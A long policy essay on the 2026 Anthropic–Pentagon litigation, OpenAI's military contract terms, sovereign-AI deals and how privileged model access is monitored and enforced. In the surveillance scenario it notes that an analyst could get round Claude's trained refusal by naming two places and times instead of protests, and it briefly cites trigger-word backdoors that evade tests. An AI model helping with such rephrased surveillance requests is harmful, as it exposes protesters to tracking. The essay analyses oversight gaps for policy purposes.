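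Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

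Hegseth had issued designations under two procurement laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal district court in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. By then, more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

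### What Judge Lin decided

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides later asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

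On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The judges based their decision on the balance of harms, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They did not make a final ruling on the law, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

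Lin's summary judgment of 27 August decided the San Francisco case without a trial. She ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds.

The first was the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric in his post, and Michael had written in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because the company was hostile in the press. Nobody in the government had recorded a concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public.

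She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by penalizing Anthropic without first giving it notice and a chance to respond, and that the government had not shown the matter was too urgent to wait.

The third ground was administrative law, which requires agencies to stay within their powers, follow set procedures and have adequate reasons. Lin found that Section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth's boycott, that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, that the department had skipped required steps, and that the designation was arbitrary. Lin also found that most of the civilian agencies that had dropped Anthropic had broken a separate provision of administrative law.

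Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim measures. She also wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Anthropic therefore has no right to a contract on its own terms, and the judgment does not require the Pentagon to accept the two exceptions. In Lin's view, however, the government may not punish a vendor across the economy for criticising the government's position.

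According to the judge's order, the government first suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but dropped the main part of this claim. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and it can't see the prompts. The government also conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The Justice Department had argued at a July hearing that such models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This worry is reasonable because Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary tests can miss behaviour that trigger words set off, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

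### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and what followed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "manipulate." Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Katsas held that a company can manipulate a product without meaning harm. He reasoned that Anthropic does so by training Claude not to do certain things. The law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," he wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

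| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing before the penalty | Required | Not required, given the need for speed |
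| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts could disagree about intent without contradicting each other, because the two laws are worded differently. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. Both courts noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it publicly. Lin concluded from this that officials did not believe the company was dangerous and wanted to make an example of it. The majority in Washington took it as evidence that the criticism had not bothered officials.

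Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the verbs around it. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces limits it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that a software company that can push updates, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might also qualify. By the same reasoning, every developer that trains a model to refuse anything is manipulating it. Each developer now depends on the secretary choosing not to designate it, though the ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to designate them all.

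Parnell said the decision "completely validates" the Pentagon's position. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive, which is weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests it denied.

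Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. These prohibitions are much broader than the two exceptions at issue in court, so he may have been describing the terms that Anthropic had offered to relax.

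For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can still buy it. On 27 October Anthropic announced a discount agreement with the GSA that covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Hegseth's wider boycott has no legal force, but National Law Review notes that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, because they can't easily tell whether the Pentagon's ban covers, say, a personnel tool that runs on Claude.

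### OpenAI's terms of February and March

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI has released part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The company says the deal still protects its published red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

The contract's wording is narrower than those red lines. It prohibits independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the prohibition would have no effect if none of these required human control. The February wording on surveillance was similarly tied to existing legal authorities and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

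OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March, after users protested by moving to Claude. It provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and extends the ban to tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

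OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to them would not loosen it. In the published extract, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date that would fix it to one version. The surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives, which could mean whichever ones apply at the time. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes would affect it.

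The Decoder reported that many observers were puzzled that the Pentagon accepted these terms after rejecting Anthropic's. One likely reason is that OpenAI's February limits mostly restated what the law and the department already required, while Anthropic's would also have barred some lawful uses. This explanation fits the March amendment less well, because the amendment's ban on tracking people with bought data may go beyond existing law. But the ban begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could read as limiting it to surveillance that is already illegal.

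### Testing the limits on two cases

Suppose an analyst at a military agency has bought phone location records covering a million Americans. She asks a model to list everyone who attended two political protests. Assume the agency could lawfully buy and search the records without a warrant.

In the second case, a model ranks 100 possible targets in a foreign war by military value. An officer reviews the list and approves each strike.

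| Request | Anthropic's two prohibitions | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, as amended in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| List protesters from bought location data | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Rank targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic's prohibition is the clearest on the protesters because it applies whether or not the search is lawful. It would be less clear if the analyst searched for 50 people instead of a million, since "mass" has no obvious threshold. OpenAI's amendment avoids that problem by covering the tracking of any number of people, but only if it is deliberate, so an agency could argue that it was looking for foreign agents and found the Americans by accident.

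Even a clear prohibition has little effect if nobody detects breaches. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitoring system can't block anything. The company would learn of the protest search only from a leak, an investigation or the agency itself. Claude might still refuse because of its training, but the analyst could avoid this by specifying two places and times instead of mentioning protests.

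OpenAI has a better chance of noticing, because it runs its own classifiers in the cloud and has staff with security clearances working on the deployment. If these staff read a random 1% of requests and an agency sent 100 like the analyst's, they would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of detection could be far lower, because they would also have to recognise it, and a table of phone identifiers doesn't show who owns the phones or how the agency got the data. OpenAI hasn't published how much its staff can read.

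Neither company's limits prohibit the target list, because a human approves the strikes. The published terms don't specify how careful that approval must be. An officer who reviews 100 targets in 50 minutes spends 30 seconds on each, and may do little more than confirm the model's ranking. A strike approved this way would comply with both sets of terms, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from one the model had chosen.

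OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the device. The cloud-only limit is an obstacle for a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still send instructions to a weapon with a reliable link. For such a weapon, the limit depends on the contract and the classifiers.

### OpenAI's claim about its rivals

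OpenAI claimed that its competitors had cut back their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It didn't name the competitors in that passage, but elsewhere in the same statement it said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one.

Amodei disagreed in a memo to his staff, which The Information published and the government later cited in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as lies. He was attacking a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business to it, and the court did not examine whether he was right about the technology.

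The facts in Lin's order partly support OpenAI's description of Anthropic. The military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic did not enforce technically, and Anthropic could not see what the department did. But Claude Gov kept some of the public version's protections, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. Anthropic therefore relied on the policy to limit the two disputed uses, but not to limit every use.

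OpenAI's claim to have better safeguards is plausible, since it can monitor and update what it hosts. But the claim is hard to check, because outsiders don't know which requests its classifiers block, what its staff see, or whether anyone has tested the system against requests like the two above. The Decoder objected that "all lawful purposes" leaves the Pentagon plenty of room.

OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be designated, and asked the government to offer every laboratory the same terms. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

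### Did Anthropic want a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

Michael's best evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, since the limit would otherwise have been absolute. But if an officer has to call the company for permission during an attack, the company is making an operational decision, whatever it intended. A fixed prohibition would have given Anthropic less say over individual operations than the exception it proposed.

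The government's other examples were weaker. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the executive made the remark to a contractor, the company took no action, and Amodei later confirmed that it had no objection. The government also cited cases in 2025 when Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The staff were using the commercial version of Claude, which was the wrong model for their work. Any vendor could have caused this problem, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it.

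The Pentagon's concern about depending on a supplier that rules out certain missions is more persuasive than its claim of sabotage. But choosing another supplier solves that problem, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified systems. With so many alternatives, it is hard to see why the Pentagon also needed a boycott to remove the two limits.

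### What a contract can enforce

Someone drafting such a contract should ask of each limit who would notice a breach and who could stop it.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| No use by a named agency; no copies on weapons or other devices | The developer, while it hosts the model | It controls the accounts and keeps the weights |
| No help with tasks that are recognisable from the request | The developer | Trained refusals and, if it hosts the model, filters |
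| No surveillance of Americans with bought data | A court, if evidence of a breach emerges | Somebody entitled to sue has to find out and prove the purpose |
| Careful human review of each target | Usually nobody outside the agency | Only its own records show how the officer decided |
| No misuse of an answer after it leaves the system | Usually nobody outside the agency | The developer can't follow the output |

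Inspectors general and Congress can sometimes examine what happens inside an agency, but the vendor and ordinary courts cannot count on access to the same information.

Limits that a developer can enforce itself now carry a legal risk. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI had manipulated the product, as Anthropic did by training Claude. OpenAI might be more exposed than Anthropic was, because it can change its safeguards while the system is running. The contract gives OpenAI discretion over those safeguards, which would help its case, but Katsas' reading of the law doesn't exempt changes made in good faith. A vendor should get the Pentagon to agree in writing that specified refusals and urgent updates are part of the product it is buying.

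A vendor that discovered a forbidden use during a conflict might not get a court order in time to matter. Anthropic waited five months from the injunction to the summary judgment, and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract over a breach, though Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to prevent suppliers from switching off systems that the military depends on. A contract should specify whether a breach allows the vendor to suspend one user, one function or the whole service, and how long the transition would last.

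A ban on "fully" autonomous weapons or "unconstrained" monitoring leaves the agency to decide what those words mean, and better adjectives won't help if nobody outside the agency can check the limit. The drafter can instead require the agency to record who approved each target, how long the review took, what other evidence the officer consulted, and where a dataset about Americans came from, so that somebody could examine the records later. Any exception needs rules that both sides accept before an operation begins, so that no officer has to call the vendor during one.

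## Adapting models for foreign governments

A foreign government that uses an American model depends on the developer and the US government, neither of which it can overrule. Attempts to reduce this dependence are called "sovereign AI". In a contract, the term can mean four different things, though *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) equates it with having a choice of suppliers.

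| What the buyer gets | Example | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in the country | Stargate UAE | None by itself |
| Control over where its data goes | OpenAI's local processing in India | None by itself |
| A model tuned to local language, law or politics | The ChatGPT version that OpenAI reportedly planned with G42 | More refusals, fewer, or both |
| A separately trained model | Jais and K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates | Whoever trains the model decides |

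The second kind of adaptation changes little. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI began letting Indian businesses use GPT-6 Luna, one of its models, on computers in India so that their data can stay in the country, according to Mint's *OpenAI goes local in India, enables in-country GPT-6 Luna API inference* (2026). That helps a bank with strict data rules, but Luna should refuse the same requests in India as in the United States.

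Even a separately trained model may leave a country dependent on others. The entrepreneur Dmitry Penkov points out in RTVI's *«Отключить могут в любой момент»* that a national model can still run on imported chips. He judges sovereignty by whether the country could keep the system running after a supplier changed its rules.

### What four arrangements deliver

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments, in May 2025 and aimed for ten national or regional projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). According to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, the programme offers local data centres, customised ChatGPT services for citizens, security controls and funds for start-ups. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) identified the extent of the customisation as one of the big open questions.

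Individual deals are often more modest than the full offer. Under the memorandum that Chile signed in November 2026, OpenAI will support the use of AI in public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups, none of which requires a different model. In Estonia, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT, but for schools rather than a security service. It is piloting a version for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

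The Emirates have gone much further. The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the Stargate UAE data centre would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026). The first advanced chips had arrived by May (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In June, officials expected the first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus to start running by the end of the year (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

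Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes four agreements that organisations in Abu Dhabi signed with OpenAI in November. The state oil company will run GPT models on computers inside the country, and the sovereign investor Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. The government is also translating some of its regulations into a form that software can read, so that AI can help officials check permit applications, though officials still make the final decisions. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that only one pilot exists so far, for food imports. The fourth agreement is a five-year deal between OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, to spread OpenAI's models across government, business and education.

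That announcement omits the deal that matters most for refusals. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. It is unclear whether the companies finished or dropped this version.

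Mistral, a private French company, lets governments and other customers run its models on their own computers, and some of the models are open-weight. A defence ministry that ran an open-weight model this way could keep using it after a dispute with Mistral and could train it to refuse less without asking permission. It would still depend on American chip designs, since Mistral's own computing platform uses Nvidia's architecture. It might also get a weaker model. The researcher Jonas Geiping said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

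When the US government's June order cut off foreign customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they had none of these protections because Anthropic controlled the service.

### Fewer refusals for officials

A foreign agency may want fewer refusals for the same reasons as an American one, but none of the national deals described above is known to give officials a more permissive model. The changes Albergotti reported for the Emirates would restrict the model or shift its political outlook, whereas Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less when handling classified material.

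A developer that agrees to relax refusals for a foreign government should be wary of contract terms that allow any lawful use. In a state where insulting the ruler is a crime, such terms would let police use the model to find out who wrote an anonymous insult. The government could also expand the permitted uses by changing the law. Listing the permitted tasks in the contract, such as analysing malware on government networks, avoids both problems.

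Even a list of tasks won't catch every misuse. A tourism board might ask a model to sort a million hotel reviews by how critical they are, and an interior ministry might ask it to do nearly the same with a million posts about the government. An officer who read 500 posts a day would need 2,000 working days to sort them, so a model that does it overnight makes a new kind of surveillance practical.

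### More refusals and altered answers for citizens

A government may also want a model that gives its citizens less information than the global version would. According to Albergotti, OpenAI plans to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates but to adapt it where local law prohibits some content, and to tell users when it does so. In his hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a notice that the request breaks the law.

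North Korea has a far more restrictive system, which it first showed to the public in October 2026. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT po severokorejsku* describes how a classifier checks each question before the model receives it. An on-screen warning permits only questions about science and technology, forbids social and political ones, and makes the user responsible for any misuse. Analysts at 38 North, an American research project on North Korea, think North Korean engineers probably adapted a foreign open-weight model, which they could have done without the developer's consent.

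A developer can impose such limits with a filter or through training, and the choice affects what it can disclose. A filter leaves a record of each blocked exchange, so the developer can notify the user and count the cases. If the developer instead trains the model to describe a royal succession in the government's preferred terms, it has no record of the answer the model would otherwise have given. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets by training the existing model further. Training makes sense for dialects, but a legal restriction is easier to inspect when it is a filter.

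### What OpenAI says it won't change

OpenAI published its rules on localisation on 6 February 2026, the day Albergotti's article appeared. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to two sets of limits.

The first set of limits applies to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic life.

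The second set is more specific but covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change their language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will tell users in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

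The consumer rules might not cover a version for Emirati officials, because it wouldn't be a consumer product. They also might not cover an app that a partner such as G42 builds on OpenAI's models and offers to the public. The political line that Albergotti's source described would plainly conflict with the consumer rules, but it would conflict with the universal rules only if it amounted to manipulation. OpenAI could settle the matter by applying its disclosure rule to every localised version that citizens use, whoever operates it.

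A notice that a model has withheld facts lets users look for them elsewhere, which is an advantage over silent censorship. But even where disclosure applies, it doesn't protect users whose government can find out who asked. A developer should therefore ask which local authorities can demand user records before it agrees to keep them in a country.

### How to test a localised version

OpenAI's localisation policy contains rules but no test results. A useful test would put the same questions to the global and the local version, and would report officials' requests separately from citizens' questions. In the hypothetical results below, the overall refusal rate hides both changes:

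| | Global version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 500 requests typical of officials | 100 | 20 |
| Refusals in 500 political questions typical of citizens | 20 | 100 |
| Overall refusal rate | 12% | 12% |

Counting refusals would also miss altered answers, because a model could answer every political question with the government's account and never refuse. Reviewers therefore need to compare pairs of answers without knowing which version produced each, and mark any facts that only one of them includes. Some reviewers should know the country well but live beyond its government's reach. Reviewers should test each question in both English and the local language, since training on local material may affect answers in one language more than in the other.

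### Who decides which governments qualify

The US government has its own process for promoting and approving AI exports. The Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips to applications, for "trusted foreign buyers" (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). The commerce secretary selects packages after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office. The chosen groups may get diplomatic help and faster reviews of export licences. The department had picked 33 groups by 19 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then the programme had replaced "AI" in its name with "SI", for super intelligence. The programme also supports OpenAI's partnership with Chile.

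Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the selection criteria, which include the national interest, export controls, cybersecurity and the end use of the technology. A proposal is stronger if American involvement could win a buyer away from suppliers in a "country of concern", currently China. End use is the only listed criterion that might cover how a government treats its own citizens. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

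Chips need approval too, and in November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). A third can go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centres that American companies operate there. Qatar must meet rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance. Eight days earlier, the bureau had issued a rule to stop buyers getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). These conditions control who uses the chips, but not whether a model running on them helps to track dissidents.

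The US government has also restricted access to particular models. According to Greenberg Traurig, the June order against Anthropic was the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. Companies may also have had to block indirect use, such as a foreign employee's request sent to Fable 5 through an internal tool. Later that month, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only in the United States, and the government approved each customer individually, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *OpenAI déploie son nouveau modèle sous tutelle du gouvernement américain* (2026). The limits evidently eased, because Britain's AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by late July.

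The decision to adapt a model for a foreign government could rest with the company, its home government, or both. The home government knows more about espionage and alliances, but it may approve a sale to a repressive ally for strategic reasons. The company wants the sale, though it can examine the agency and its intended use in more detail. Requiring both to agree lets either block a bad deal, although a company may find it hard to turn down a customer that its own government favours.

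The company should also keep its investors from influencing its decision. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote that the Emirates might again be crucial as Altman sought another $50 billion. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, told WAM (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026) that talks with the Emirates began in 2023 over whether there would be enough chips and energy. None of this shows that OpenAI relaxed a rule for an investor, but the people who approve a government version shouldn't also be responsible for raising money or finding electricity.

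A developer deciding whether to adapt a model for a foreign government would do better to start from Anthropic's criteria for exceptions to its usage policy than from a list of friendly countries. The criteria apply to the particular agency, so a developer using them would rightly treat a health ministry differently from a secret police force in the same country.

### After a change of regime

A government that qualifies today may not qualify in five years. If a disqualifying change, such as a coup, has a 3% chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one is about 14% over a five-year contract and 46% over 20 years. The longer period is the relevant one for a customer that holds the weights, because it can keep using them for as long as they remain useful.

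After a coup, the new rulers would take over the agencies' accounts and perhaps the buildings where the model runs. A developer that controls the service could close the accounts at once. If it had placed computers in the country, the new rulers might also be able to copy the weights from them. Encryption and remote locks would help prevent this, but only if they were in place before the coup.

The contract should define the events that trigger a review, such as cancelled elections, the closure of a court that supervises the agency, or the agency's transfer to another ministry. A vaguer standard, such as "democratic decline", would be easy to dispute while the new government kept using the model. Relaxed permissions should expire by default here too, within a year.

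### Who can withdraw access

Governments that buy sovereign AI want a service nobody can switch off, which conflicts with the need of a developer worried about repression to be able to cut off access. The Anthropic episode strengthened the buyers' case. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) noted that the department had never explained them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process with a basis in statute. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

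A spokesman for the European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Researchers quoted in the article agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could match Fable 5 and preferred contracts that guarantee access, backed by data-centre investment and credible trade threats.

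Europe's official position moved towards Rieck's view. A European Commission plan of 7 July acknowledged that opaque processes outside the EU often determine who can use the best models, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). But Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, told Raconteur in *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put productivity and performance first. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) nevertheless found in October that the shutdown had increased Europe's desire for sovereignty.

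The developer and the buyer could each get part of what they want by agreeing on separate withdrawal terms for the standard model and the extra permissions. The developer could promise a year's notice before ending the standard model, which hospitals and permit offices may depend on, but keep the right to end the extra permissions within an hour. If it did so, the buyer would lose the sensitive uses but keep the rest of the system. No developer can promise that its own government will respect such terms, so a cautious buyer would still keep a second supplier or an open-weight model in reserve.

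### Whether the deals are worth making

Supporters claim that these deals give American developers influence over what other countries use. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI" and the autocratic kind. A security document for OpenAI for Countries shows that OpenAI also wants to extend American technological leadership and keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the dependence that such deals involve and said his country was "not hedging".

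The argument from influence has some merit. A state that OpenAI turns away can use an open-weight model, as North Korea seems to have done, and no outside company will make it tell users what is missing. If OpenAI keeps to its disclosure rule, citizens would be better informed than they would be in that case. Albergotti also expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run small open models on their phones.

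The argument against adapting models for foreign governments is that better models could make repressive governments more capable. A weak open model may be enough to block questions, but the best models would help more with harder tasks, such as reading a population's messages in several dialects and finding the organisers of a protest. OpenAI acknowledges the danger by prohibiting persecution and mass surveillance. The label "democratic" offers little protection, since the United Arab Emirates is a monarchy and, as Axios observed, people disagree widely about what democratic AI means.

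How well a developer's limits hold depends largely on whether it would give up a valuable customer to enforce them. Before signing a contract, the developer can learn something about a government by asking it to accept the publication of test results, notices that tell users when an answer has been censored, and a ban on specific uses such as identifying critics. A government that wants to improve its permit offices and schools loses little by agreeing. If a government objects to the ban on identifying critics, the developer should not relax refusals for that government's security agencies.

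## Overseeing privileged access after it is granted

Vetting only shows what an applicant was like when approved. Afterwards, somebody has to monitor how the recipient uses the model, block harmful requests, end access if necessary and inform outsiders. Who can do these things depends on the recipient and on whose computers run the model.

| Recipient | Who sees the requests | Who can block one | Who can cut off access | Who outside learns of abuse |
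|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Colleagues who review the logs | The company's monitors and staff on call | The company | A regulator, if the abuse meets a legal threshold |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator, and the developer if it hosts the model | Mostly the evaluator | The developer, if it hosts the model | The lender and the owners of affected systems, once the evaluator tells them |
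| Vetted companies and researchers | The developer, if it keeps records | The developer | The developer | Often only the victim |
| Home-state agencies, on classified networks | The agency, and sometimes cleared staff of the developer | The agency, and the developer if it runs the filters | The agency, and the developer if it hosts the model | An inspector general or a congressional committee, if somebody alerts it |
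| Foreign governments | The developer while it hosts the model, otherwise only the government | The same | The developer or its home government, unless the buyer has a copy | Often nobody |

A developer's own staff are the easiest users to monitor because the company owns the logs. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so automated monitors and on-call staff have to block harmful requests. The company can close an employee's account immediately, unless the offender is the executive who would have to order the closure. Outsiders learn of abuse only if the company reports it, an employee speaks up or a victim notices.

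An evaluator sees its own runs, and a developer that hosts the model sees what the agent sends to the model. But the agent's commands run on the evaluator's machines, so the evaluator is usually the one who can stop them. The developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to a copy running elsewhere. The developer may also learn of a breach late, as OpenAI did when AISI took six days to report its July incident.

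With vetted companies, the developer holds most of the controls. It can read whatever records it keeps, block requests with the remaining classifiers and suspend the account. Reporting to outsiders is the weak point. OpenAI's terms for biology research require an institution to report misuse to OpenAI but do not require it to tell the police or the public, so the target of an attack may learn of it before any other outsider does.

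While the developer hosts the model, it can see and block a foreign government's requests, just as it can a vetted company's. Once the model runs on the government's own computers, only the government can do this, and the developer may have to rely on the government to delete its copy. A local court, parliament or newspaper might uncover abuse, but a repressive government may control all three.

### The classified case

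Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, block a request or switch the model off, so the Pentagon holds all three controls. OpenAI kept some of these controls by hosting its models and having cleared staff work on the deployment. But those staff can't tell the public about classified requests, so they can only warn the company or the government.

Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the missile strike that killed an estimated 120 schoolchildren in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations there. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he replied, according to Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. But he said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, and he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. He may be right, but Anthropic can't confirm either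 point from its own records if it doesn't know how its model was used. By June the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility for it.

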